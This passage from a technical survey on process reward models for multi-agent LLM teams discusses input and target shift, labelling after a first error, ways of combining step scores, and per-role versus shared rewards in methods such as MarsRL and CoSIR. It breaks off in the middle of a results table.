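In a team with a critic, a successful run may contain a wrong solution, a criticism and a corrected solution. Many PRMs were never trained on labelled text like this. Lee and colleagues followed common practice and trained their discriminative PRM only up to the first wrong step, assuming that everything after it is wrong too. For such a scorer, any text that continues after a mistake has effectively zero probability under the training distribution, p_train.

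ProcessBench can be used for a test with single-author solutions, because 15.3% of its cases contain a wrong step but end in the correct answer. Lee and colleagues found that PRMs were particularly poor at recognising these answers as correct. Increasing the model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the outcome models but made the PRMs worse, possibly because a larger PRM learns the faulty assumption more thoroughly. The outcome models were using more than the final answer, since their performance dropped significantly when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

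Some of these solutions may have reached the answer by luck rather than by correcting the error. A PRM that flags the incorrect step in them is working as trained. The problem arises when a program rejects a whole solution because of one bad step. In a critique-and-revision team, that rule would penalize every successful repair.

That consequence for teams is still an inference. The AFlow runs on which both reward models did badly can contain two contradictory attempts. This fits the explanation, but those runs also differ from ordinary solutions in several other ways.

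### Wording, format and quotation

Agents paraphrase each other, quote earlier messages and put results into whatever format the next agent needs. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on surface changes like these, but in single answers. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test, and applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better.

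In the original mathematics test, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The models had evidently been using the box as a clue to correctness. In a multi-agent transcript, a boxed answer would normally appear only near the end, so a search would have to rank the earlier messages without that clue.

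Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own and measured its accuracy in four areas, in percent:

| Area | Original pairs | Changed pairs | Points lost to paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 |

The overall losses include results from tests with deliberate typos, ciphers and misleading code comments, so they would overstate the effect of ordinary messages between agents. The paraphrase column is probably closer to the effect of changing the author. Paraphrasing affects both answers in a pair, yet it reverses some rankings, so one can't assume that the effect of an unfamiliar style will cancel out when all candidates share it.

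One of the stranger changes places the better answer in quotation marks before the question and adds an instruction to ignore it. This resembles a team transcript, where a critic's message can quote a solution that the scorer should not simply accept, although the critic's quotation carries useful information. None of these tests used messages between agents, so the effect of quotation in a team is also an inference.

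Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that adds a penalty to the training loss:

α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

where r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y an answer, ỹ a paraphrase of it, and α the strength of the penalty. The penalty cut the loss of accuracy on reasoning from 20.7 to 15.8 points and on chat from 15.3 to 7.9. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points. Although the model learned only from paraphrases, it became more robust to other changes too, which makes the method a reasonable candidate for scoring agents' messages.

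### Role prompts and speaker labels

A role prompt affects both the style of a message and the job it has to do. The closest large test, in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025), used fictional characters. It gave reward models pairs of dialogues that differed only in the last message, under system prompts such as "You are Harry Potter". The two 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, the family that Venkataramani and colleagues used, matched the human annotators' choices on 64% and 70% of the pairs. Several older reward models were close to 50%. A model of the same size that Ding and colleagues trained on role-play rankings reached 88%.

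That gap reflects both the change in input and a change in the correct scores, because the annotators valued vivid, in-character writing, which a general reward model has little reason to prefer. The general-purpose judges also lacked their usual advantage. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 68% of the pairs, slightly less often than the better Skywork model.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the role prompts of problem-solving agents. It had scorers rank answers by how well each followed its instructions, then compared the rankings with human labels using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. No dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2, while GPT-5-mini reached 0.519, Gemini 3 Pro 0.609 and human raters 0.755. A Verifier told to give only the final answer should score well for "410" and badly for a full derivation.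 A reward model with a correlation of 0.2 or less would often get such a case wrong.

Wen and colleagues found that system prompts and earlier turns made it harder for judges to compare whole answers. When GPT-5-mini checked each requirement separately, however, its correlation differed little: 0.523 for single-turn instructions, 0.510 for instructions spread over several turns and 0.523 for those in system prompts. The three groups contain different instructions, so neither result isolates the effect of the system prompt or the history.

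*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which puts a line such as "I am a woman" before an otherwise unchanged answer and checks whether the reward model's preference changes. Replacing that line with "Solver" or "Verifier" would isolate the effect of a speaker label. Until someone runs this test on agents' messages, the harm from role prompts and labels remains an inference.

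### Turn order, routing and partial views

Dividing a text into turns can make it harder for a language model to use. In *MARS-Bench* (2025), a test of conversations about sports events, models were less accurate when they received the same content over 10 or 20 turns instead of one. The models were answering questions rather than scoring answers, so the result is only weak evidence of how a scorer built on a similar model would perform.

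Yazdani and colleagues provide some evidence on routing from multi-agent transcripts. They ran GSM8K with three message graphs, and guided search reduced the gap between the best and worst graphs from 9.0 points to about 2. Their PRM can evidently be useful under more than one graph. But we can't tell from these figures how much a scorer loses when it moves from a familiar graph to a new one, because extra search might narrow the gap with any decent scorer.

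When an agent sees only part of the conversation, a sensible message from it can look odd to a scorer that sees the whole record. For example, a Reviser that received only a tip may derive the number of VIP tickets again, which the scorer could mistake for pointless repetition. Yazdani and colleagues found that a scorer did better on multi-agent transcripts with the full record than with one agent's view, but their finding is about how much information the scorer needs, not the harm from an unfamiliar input.

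### New questions and new authors

PRMs can withstand some change in their input. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a PRM choosing among 100 solutions to each of 224 science and mathematics questions from recent exams beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. When Yazdani and colleagues applied their PRM to a related dataset, it scored 3.7 to 9.3 points lower than a PRM trained on that dataset, but it still beat a simple baseline that ranks messages by the probability the agent's own model assigns them. They fixed the team separately for each dataset, so a new team may account for part of the loss.

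A change of author is harder to isolate. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example in which GPT-4o reasons through a problem, a large Qwen model sets up equations and a small one tries numbers. They gave a PRM similar questions and steps from a database as reference material. Its average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 59.9 to 63.0 with similar steps, to 65.0 with similar questions and to 65.8 with both. Unfamiliar questions may therefore matter more than unfamiliar styles of solution, although worked examples can help a model for other reasons.

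Yazdani and colleagues tested this directly on multi-agent transcripts. They trained their PRM on teams of Qwen agents and then replaced every agent with a Llama model. With tree search, the PRM still beat the probability baseline by 8.7 to 13.0 points. They didn't compare it with a PRM trained on Llama transcripts, so we don't know how much the switch hurt performance. They also replaced all the agents together, so the experiment doesn't test transcripts in which different models write different turns.

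In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), scorers trained on a weaker model's solutions chose among stronger models' solutions. The outcome reward models did worse than before, and the process reward models helped less. The paper attributes this partly to unfamiliar text and partly to the step labels, which reflected the weaker model's chance of finishing the problem.

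## How the meaning of a good step changes

A weaker model and a stronger model have different chances of solving a problem from the same partial solution. A PRM trained to predict the weaker model's chance will misjudge partial solutions that the stronger model will finish, even if the text resembles its training data. The same can happen when a PRM trained on a single model scores partial solutions that a team will finish.

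The value of a partial transcript s depends on π, the downstream agents that continue it. With R as the final reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), it is

V^π(s) = E[ R | s, π ]

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses the same definition for a single language model, under the name "success probability". A target shift occurs when

V^train(s) ≠ V^use(s) for the same s,

where "train" stands for the model whose continuations produced the labels, and "use" for the agents that will actually continue. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits a scorer's error along the same line:

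ŝ(s) − V^use(s) = [ ŝ(s) − V^train(s) ] + [ V^train(s) − V^use(s) ]

The first bracket is the scorer's error on the task it learned. More training data of the same kind can reduce this error, and an input shift increases it. The second bracket is the target shift, which stays the same size even if the scorer predicts its training labels perfectly.

### Two drafts that change places

Suppose a search has to choose between two drafts of a solution. Draft A is nearly finished but contains a slip, which a lone author repairs 20% of the time and a team with a checker repairs 80% of the time. A repaired draft always leads to the right answer, and an unrepaired one never does. Draft B has no mistakes but stops early. These invented numbers give the following values:

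| | Lone author continues | Team with a checker continues |
|---|---|---|
| Draft A (contains a slip) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Draft B (clean but incomplete) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A PRM trained on the lone author's continuations scores draft A at 0.2 and draft B at 0.5, which are that author's true success rates from each draft. The program therefore keeps B, and the team succeeds 60% of the time instead of the 80% it would have reached with A. Choosing a draft at random would have given 70%. A PRM can thus do worse than chance in a team even when its scores are accurate for the lone author.

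The order flips because the team adds 0.6 to the value of A and only 0.1 to the value of B, and this difference of 0.5 exceeds B's original lead of 0.3. If the checker repaired fewer than 60% of slips, B would still be the better choice. A shift that preserves the order doesn't affect a ranking, but it would cause errors in a program that uses the scores as probabilities, for instance to decide how many drafts to keep.

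A PRM trained on human correctness labels would also choose B, because those labels mark an error as wrong regardless of which agent continues. The PRM still predicts whether a step is correct, but it was never trained to predict the team's chance of success.

The lone author's low repair rate is plausible because, according to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models are vulnerable to early errors and have limited ability to correct themselves. The checker's 80% is only an assumption, and a real checker may miss slips or reject good drafts.

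The value of a step can depend heavily on later agents, as it does in one of the teams built by Yazdani and colleagues. In this critique-and-revision team, the Reviser speaks on every problem without seeing the first solution, and its role prompt always states that the previous answer was wrong. The Reviser therefore can't pass on even a perfect solution from the first Solver. The value of that solution is the chance that the Reviser solves the problem again, given the question and a one-line tip. If an agent working alone had written the same solution, its value would be 1.

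Once a transcript is finished, no agent can change the result, so its value is 1 or 0 for every team. A shift in value therefore can't explain why both reward models did badly on AFlow's finished runs.

### Labels that depend on the completer

A step's label can change with the model that continues the solution from that step. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions twice, once using continuations by a Qwen model and once using those by a Llama model. They had fine-tuned both models on the same data. The two sets of hard labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions grew longer.

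Some of that disagreement is probably sampling noise. If a step has a true success rate of 10% and each label is based on eight continuations, two labelling runs by the same model would agree only 51% of the time. Without a repeat run by one model, we can't tell from the 79% figure how much of the disagreement comes from changing the completer.

Yang and colleagues also trained one PRM on labels from Qwen's continuations and another on an LLM judge's labels for the same solutions. Each PRM then chose among 64 complete answers to every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When Qwen wrote the answers, accuracy was 76.0% with the continuation-trained PRM and 78.6% with the judge-trained one. When Llama wrote them, accuracy was 43.6% and 51.8% respectively. A complete answer has the same true value whichever model wrote it, so the larger gap on Llama's answers must come from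 the scorer's error on unfamiliar text or from noise in its training labels. The gap is therefore only indirect evidence that continuation labels tie a scorer to the model that wrote the continuations.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers confuse correctness with value when they train a PRM on continuations and then use it to detect wrong steps. On a hard problem, the model completing the solution often fails even after a correct step, so labels based on its continuations mark good steps as bad. In their tests on error-free solutions, the PRM trained on continuations accepted 91.2% on GSM8K but only 54.4% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The PRM trained on an LLM judge's labels for the same data accepted 99.0% and 95.4%, respectively.

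PRMs of this type can also be too lenient. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd, an older public dataset of continuation labels, accepted 95.0% of the error-free solutions on Omni-MATH but found only 4.0% of the errors. The two labelling methods also disagree about where individual solutions go wrong. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where continuations and the judge placed the error at the same step, about 40% of the data remained. A PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

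They recommend hard labels because stricter thresholds made the PRM worse at both finding errors and choosing answers. But hard labels don't record how often a step leads to success, which matters when searching through a team's partial transcripts.

The best completer for producing labels also need not be the model that writes the solutions. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) measures each step by how much it changes the success rate of a separate "prover" model. If the writing model almost always fails, its success rate stays near zero and hardly distinguishes one step from another. A very weak prover has the same problem. Developers must therefore choose a completer in single-agent training too, but in a team the agents that speak next determine the result.

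Yazdani and colleagues trained their PRM on rollouts of the team it would guide, which should remove most of the mismatch. Some may remain, because the labels came from a tree search with 40 simulations per problem, while the later search used 10. They also compared three message graphs using a PRM trained only on the pipeline. With tree search, the other two teams came within 2 points of the pipeline's accuracy. So the search can still work when the downstream agents change, at least when every agent is the same small model.

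### After the first mistake

Correctness labels also pose a problem because they usually stop at the first error. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues trained on steps after that point, and benchmarks follow the same convention. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists several in which a scorer must locate the first error, in subjects from school mathematics to medicine.

The convention makes sense for a short solution by one author, because the author usually builds on the mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the underlying rule that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is correct. The paper restricts this rule to reasoning without reflection or backtracking, since a later step could otherwise correct an earlier one.

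A team with a critic works by correcting errors after they occur. Suppose a Solver finds that there are 22 VIP tickets and then gives 550 as the answer. A checker objects that 550 is the extra income from VIP pricing, and the Solver subtracts the two revenues to get 410. The first-error convention labels the count as correct and the 550 as wrong, but it has no label for the objection or the correction, which led to the right answer.

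Yang and colleagues replaced the convention with two rules for long solutions in which one model corrects itself. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. The four messages above would then be labeled correct, wrong, correct, correct. When OpenAI's o1 applied the rules, human checkers accepted 96.3% of its judgments, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's.

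To see whether existing PRMs cope with repairs, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions that all end in the right answer. One set contains no wrong steps, and the other contains mistakes that the author later corrected. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each PRM recognised as correct:

| PRM | No wrong steps | Mistake later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
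| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79 | 27 |

The first of these, the PRM that Venkataramani and colleagues used to guide teams, loses only 10 points. Leniency may explain part of this good result, since a scorer that accepted everything would score 100 in both columns. In a separate test of single steps, this PRM accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it accepted were wrong. The sets may also differ in difficulty. In other data from Yang and colleagues, harder problems led to longer solutions with more reflection, so the scores in the second column could be partly due to length.

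The PRM trained under the new rules reached an F1 of 82.8 on single steps, compared with 76.8 for the best alternative. When choosing among 64 answers, it got 81.6% right on MATH500, compared with 77.8% for the runner-up. On AIME24, it tied with MathShepherd at 8 of 30 questions.

A further comparison suggests that labels after the first error matter less than these results imply. Yang and colleagues trained another PRM on labels only up to the first error, adding solutions until the total number of labels matched. Both PRMs reached 79.2% on MATH500 when choosing from 64 answers. The PRM with the later labels led by two questions on AIME24 and needed fewer training solutions.

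A scorer must also track whether a mistake still affects the argument. *GPRM* (2026) reports that PRMs that judged steps without access to their earlier verdicts found the first error but then broke the chain of judgement in 45.1% of cases. Giving them those verdicts reduced this to 35.5%. In a team, the scorer would also have to drop an old verdict once another agent had fixed the problem.

### Combining the scores of a repaired run

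Suppose a PRM gives the four messages of the repaired ticket solution scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. A rival transcript never makes a clear mistake but never looks convincing either, and scores 0.6 on all four messages. The rule for combining the scores decides which one wins:

| Rule | Repaired transcript | Steady transcript | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | Steady |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.13 | Steady |
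| Mean | 0.73 | 0.60 | Repaired |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.60 | Repaired |

If each score is the probability that its step is correct, and errors are independent, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Multiplying makes little sense if the scores are values, because the 0.1 was a forecast at the second message, and the 0.95 at the end replaces it with one that accounts for the repair.

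Zhang and colleagues compared rules for combining step scores on complete single-author solutions. The last score selected better answers than the minimum or the product for PRMs trained on continuations, while the minimum and product worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Yazdani and colleagues rank finished transcripts by the mean even though their scores are values, so an early forecast of failure still lowers the score of a run that recovered.

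Using the minimum step score also causes a problem during search. Once a transcript contains a step scored 0.1, no continuation can score higher than 0.1, so a repair and a repetition of the mistake will usually tie. The product, mean and last score all rank candidates in the same order when each candidate adds one scored step to the same transcript, but their rankings can differ when a message contains several steps or the candidates come from different branches.

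Relying on the last score also has a drawback, because it can turn a PRM into an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so even their minimum score often depends on how the answer looks.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* outlines another approach as a conceptual extension, in which a scorer would first remove retracted content and then evaluate only the reasoning still in use. Removing the 550 would leave the repaired transcript with a minimum score of 0.9. In a team, deciding what to remove would be hard because a critic's objection can be wrong.

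### Valid steps towards the wrong goal

In the ticket transcript that ends in 550, every calculation is correct. The only false claim is that 550 answers the question, and that claim may not appear until the last message.

A plan can introduce this mistake before any calculation. Suppose the Planner writes "find the number of VIP tickets and multiply it by the price difference". Yazdani and colleagues list links for their pipeline that give the Solver this plan without the question. The Solver can follow the plan perfectly and still produce 550. Its work is good when judged by its instructions, but its message would have zero value without the Verifier, which receives the question and could notice the substitution.

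Existing PRMs are poorly suited to this. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, whether they output numbers or write critiques. The paper attributes this partly to the training data, where even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the decisive error. The product 25 × 22 should be even harder for a PRM to reject, because it is correct.

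### Messages that are neither true nor false

Much of what agents write to each other isn't a step in a derivation. Some messages have no truth value, and for others the truth value is only part of what matters:

| Message | Invented example | What its value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Find both ticket counts, then compare the revenues." | Whether the Solver can carry it out |
| Question | "Does 'more' refer to total revenue?" | Whether another agent answers, and whether the answer changes the work |
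| Delegation | "Solver B, try this without algebra." | Whether Solver B is competent, and whether a later agent compares the results |
| Critique | "550 is the wrong quantity." | Whether the criticism is right, and whether the next agent acts on it |
| Agreement | "I agree with Solver A." | Whether Solver A is right, and whether the agreement ends the run |

A short message of agreement can sharply change the value. In the adaptive team of Yazdani and colleagues, the judge ends the run if at least two solvers match its own answer. If that answer is wrong, the run ends with no chance to correct it, and the value drops to zero.

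*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for single agents that act on websites. Clicking the wrong button is a poor decision, but the agent can immediately undo it with the back button. Labeling the click "incorrect" doesn't give a search program a measure of how much it set the agent back. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), which presents a PRM for long reasoning, acknowledges that its scores for quality and coherence suit mathematics and science, and that open-ended dialogue may require different criteria.

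*ProCredit* (2026) avoids judging messages altogether and measures the state of the task:

progress = (number of checks passed) / (total number of checks)

In its example, an agent has to change several settings. Reading the list of settings passes no checks, so progress stays at zero. Each correct change passes one check. This measure is hard to inflate with fluent text, but it gives no credit for finding out what needs to change. In a team that mostly plans, asks and criticises, most messages would get no credit, including those that made the later changes possible.

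### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues replace correctness with two quantities. "Promise" is the expected final reward after taking action a in state s, which reinforcement learning calls Q(s, a). "Progress" is the advantage, the amount by which the action improves on the value of the state before it:

progress = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The second equality holds because, in their setting, each action has only one possible outcome and no reward comes before the end. The value of an action therefore equals the value of the state it leads to.

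The PRM has a single output M, which estimates promise. With Q̂ as the label, the training loss is

loss = ½ ( M_t − Q̂_t )² + β · [ ( M_t − M_{t−1} ) − ( Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1} ) ]²

where β sets the weight of the second term and equals 1 in the experiments. Suppose two consecutive labels are 0.5 and 0.6. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.8 are both 0.2 too high, but they get the change right, so the second term is zero. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.4 are also off by 0.2 each, but they turn an improvement into a decline, and the second term is 0.16.

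Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM on three tasks: shopping on a simulated website, moving through a grid world, and crafting items in a text game. In their largest beam search with a 3-billion-parameter agent, AgentPRM reached 76.0% on shopping, compared with 54.5% for a PRM trained on promise alone. On crafting, the scores were 56.7% and 44.3%. On the grid world, they were almost equal, at 89.8 and 89.1. The two PRMs also differ in how they estimate their labels, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of progress. Xi and colleagues isolated it in a separate test by removing the progress term, and performance fell under every search method.

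The names "promise" and "progress" don't make the reason for the improvement fully clear. Candidates that continue the same transcript start from the same value, so promise and progress rank them identically. During a search, the program uses only M, the estimate of promise. The progress term seems to help by making that estimate more consistent from one step to the next.

Xi and colleagues justify measuring progress with the example of an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page moves the agent away from its target but makes a successful comment more likely, so an accurate estimate of promise would already reward it. The example is a better argument against measuring distance to the target page than against using promise alone.

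Both quantities still depend on who acts next, which in these experiments is always the same agent. If an author writes Draft A and Draft B equally often, the value before the draft is 0.35 when the author continues alone and 0.7 when the team takes over. Writing Draft A then lowers the value by 0.15 if the author continues alone but raises it by 0.1 if the team takes over.

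## Why one team score misleads individual agents

A draft with a mistake can be more useful to a team than a clean one if a later agent will fix the mistake. Scoring drafts by their value to the team helps a search program choose between them, but it is a poor guide for training the agent that made the mistake. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each agent, and a finished run produces only one team score. The simplest method gives that score to every agent.

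### A false report that earns a reward

*MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how a shared team reward goes wrong in a team with a Solver, a Verifier and a Corrector. The Solver writes a solution and the Verifier checks it for errors. If the Verifier finds none, the run ends. Otherwise the Corrector revises the solution using the Verifier's report. Suppose the Solver is right, the Verifier reports an error that isn't there, and the Corrector still delivers the right answer. The team's reward is 1, so the Verifier receives a reward of 1 for a false report.

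In the mirror case, the Corrector trusts the false report and replaces the right answer with a wrong one. The Solver then receives a 0 for a correct solution. On the ticket problem, where the answer is 410, a single round of checking can go six ways. The last column gives each agent the reward that its own work deserves, under rules that Liu and colleagues propose:

| Solver | Verifier | Corrector | Shared reward | Solver / Verifier / Corrector |
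|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | Finds no error | – | 1 | 1 / 1 / – |
| 410 | Reports an error | 410 | 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| 410 | Reports an error | 550 | 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 550 | Reports an error | 410 | 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| 550 | Reports an error | 550 | 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 550 | Finds no error | – | 0 | 0 / 0 / – |

Whenever the Verifier reports an error, the shared reward is wrong for exactly one agent. That agent is never the Corrector, because the Corrector's answer is also the team's answer.

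A reward model trained on the final results of team runs learns from the same labels. If the Corrector usually ignores false reports, partial transcripts that contain them still have a high value, and an accurate value model will score them highly. The score predicts the team's result well, but it doesn't measure how well the Verifier did its job.

### Noise and free-riding

Averaging over many runs partly fixes this. Suppose the Corrector keeps a right answer 90% of the time when the Verifier wrongly objects. A false report then earns 0.9 on average, while approving the correct solution earns 1, so over enough runs training will favour approval. If the Corrector always keeps the right answer, both verdicts earn 1, so the shared reward does not discourage false reports.

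Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, write in their introduction that shared rewards produce noisy and biased updates. A theorem in the same paper supports only the first half of that. For one run, it writes the update to agent k as

g_k · (R − b)

where R is the team's reward, g_k is the change in weights that would make the agent's output more likely, and b is a baseline to compare R with. If b doesn't depend on what agent k wrote in that run, the average update is the same for every b. The shared reward is the case b = 0. On average, it therefore moves each agent in the direction that improves the team's results, but individual updates can vary so much that the direction is hard to detect.

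The noise makes free-riding possible, where an agent adds nothing but still collects the rewards its teammates earn. Suppose a Thinker writes notes and a Solver gives the answer, and the Solver succeeds 75% of the time with useless notes and 80% with good ones. The Thinker then receives a score of 1 in three out of four runs even when its notes are useless. The 5-point difference reaches two standard errors only after about 560 runs with each kind of note, but training often compares 8 runs per question.

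Li and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on MATH500 and found that, in certain pairings, the partner made the Solver less accurate than it was alone. A shared reward would still have rewarded both agents equally.

Liu and colleagues found the same with newer models. They had each model play all three roles, and three of the four open models did worse as a team than as a lone Solver. The weakest fell from 73.5% to 69.7% on AIME25 and from 50.7% to 47.6% on BeyondAIME, another set of competition math problems. The exception, DeepSeek V3.1, gained 2.1 points on AIME25 and 0.7 on BeyondAIME. Liu and colleagues blame the declines on weak error detection and correction.

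Both studies used standard models that had not yet been trained as a team, so the results show that a teammate can do harm, but not that a shared reward causes the harm.

A shared reward can also work quite well. When Li and colleagues trained three small agents to vote on logic questions, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 43.5% with a shared reward, and to 45.0% when each agent's reward depended on its own effect on the vote. Voting suits a shared reward, though, because all three agents do the same job and none has to work from another's mistakes.

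### Comparing answers to different inputs

The training algorithm in most of these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which adds a difficulty of its own. A model answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. The group mean works well as the baseline b because all eight answers respond to the same prompt.

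In a team, only the first agent is certain to receive the same input on every attempt. If the team attempts the ticket problem eight times, the Verifier may receive eight different solutions. Suppose four are right and four are wrong, the Verifier judges all of them correctly, and the Corrector fails to repair any of the wrong ones. With a shared reward, each of the Verifier's four correct rejections receives an advantage of −1. Approving those wrong solutions would also have received −1, so the advantage reflects the Solver's work, not the Verifier's.

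A separate reward for the Verifier doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the Verifier recognises 90% of right solutions but only 30% of wrong ones, and the group contains equal numbers of both. Its average reward is then 0.6. Before the division by the standard deviation, the correct verdicts compare with their baselines as follows:

| Correct verdict | Compared with the mixed group | Compared with verdicts on the same solution |
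|---|---|---|
| Approves a right solution | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Catches a wrong solution | +0.4 | +0.7 |

In the mixed group, the hard verdict gets too little credit and the easy one too much. This error adds noise in a group of eight. In a large group it would cancel out on average, ignoring the division, as it does for any b that is independent of the agent's own output.

Liu and colleagues therefore compare each agent's outputs only with others that had the same input. The Solver writes eight solutions. The Verifier receives two of them and writes eight reports on each, the Corrector receives two of those reports, and so on for up to five steps, for at most 72 messages per question. If every message got eight responses, the fifth step alone would produce 32,768 messages. They argue for this grouping but don't test it against groups that mix outputs from different inputs.

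They tested how to choose the two inputs. Giving the Verifier wrong solutions where possible, and the Corrector accurate reports, worked better than choosing at random or balancing good and bad inputs. If solutions were independently right 86.5% of the time, the untrained Solver's accuracy on AIME25, two random picks would both be right in 75% of cases, leaving the Verifier no error to find.

GRPO's loss may also encourage free-riding. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces "lazy agents" in multi-agent reasoning to the structure of this loss in multi-turn training. Its remedy combines a measure of each agent's causal influence with a checkable reward for restarting the reasoning. The paper reports that this reduces lazy behaviour and beats strong baselines. If this diagnosis is right, replacing the team score with better rewards would solve only part of the problem.

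### A separate reward for each role

The direct fix for a misleading team score is to grade each agent on its own task. In MarsRL, a program compares the Solver's and the Corrector's answers with a reference answer. The Verifier earns a positive reward if it approves a correct solution or rejects an incorrect one, whatever the Corrector does next. The last column of the table above lists these rewards.

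Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in all three roles. They also trained two versions on the outputs of only some roles. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 32 runs:

| Training data | Solver alone, AIME25 | Team, AIME25 | Solver alone, BeyondAIME | Team, BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 86.5 | 85.6 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| Solver's outputs | 89.5 | 90.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
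| Verifier's and Corrector's outputs | 90.4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
| All outputs | 91.1 | 93.3 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

Training raised the team's score by 7.7 points on AIME25 and 10.5 on BeyondAIME. The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 86.5 to 93.3 on AIME25, but this compares the untrained Solver working alone with the trained team. After training, the team beat its own Solver on both tests, so the Verifier and Corrector were now raising the score instead of lowering it.

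The experiment has no version that trained all three roles with a shared reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from separate rewards and how much from additional training of any kind. The third row makes this even harder to tell, because training on the Verifier's and Corrector's outputs improved the Solver more than training on its own outputs did. The roles share one set of weights, so rewarding one role also changes the others. Liu and colleagues suspect that checking taught the model to reason at greater length, because the Solver's average output grew from 19,000 to 28,000 tokens even though the Solver wasn't trained directly.

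The trained Verifier and Corrector also worked with an unfamiliar Solver. With DeepSeek V3.1 in that role, the team reached 91.2% on AIME25, compared with 88.3% when DeepSeek played every role and 86.2% when it worked alone. This is encouraging evidence that a trained checker can carry over to solutions by a different model.

The Verifier's reward depends only on whether its verdict matches the correctness of the final answer. If a solution is wrong, a report that objects to a correct line still earns the full reward. If a solution reaches the correct answer, 410, through two mistakes that cancel out, a report that finds one of them is penalized.

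### Rewards for useful information

Many messages contain no answer to grade. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoSIR, a method that rewards messages for the information they give the other agents. CoSIR trains two to four agents on a simple game. A table rates four options on five attributes as −1, 0 or 1, and the team has to choose the option with the highest total. Each agent receives only some of the ratings, so the agents have to share the ones they have and ask for the others.

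Since the environment holds the full table and records which ratings each agent has received, a program can calculate how likely the correct option is, given each agent's information. It adds these up as "team surprisal":

Φ = − Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

A message's value is how much it lowers Φ. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, its value is two bits. Repeating the rating to agents that already know it adds no value. A question's value is the reduction that a truthful answer would bring, whether or not the other agent answers.

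Rewarding agents simply for reducing surprisal would have flaws, so Chen and colleagues add rules to address them. An agent could invent a rating that happens to favour the correct option, so a statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the agent had evidence for it. A true rating can also mislead for a while, such as when the best option's one weak attribute comes up first. Agents receive no penalty for sharing such a rating beyond the small one that applies to every statement.

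The program also grades each agent's private choice by the evidence that agent has, so a wrong choice can earn a high score if the information so far favours it. For these choices, an agent that reasons well from incomplete information isn't punished for what its teammates left out.

CoSIR also avoids the grouping problem. At each turn, the model writes 16 candidate messages from the same briefing and conversation. The program scores all 16 and continues the conversation with one picked at random.

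Chen and colleagues compared CoSIR with training in the same game on the team's final result alone. They tested both on seven other collaboration tasks, such as combining facts from separate documents. These are averages over the seven tasks, calculated from the published totals:

| Model | Before training | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
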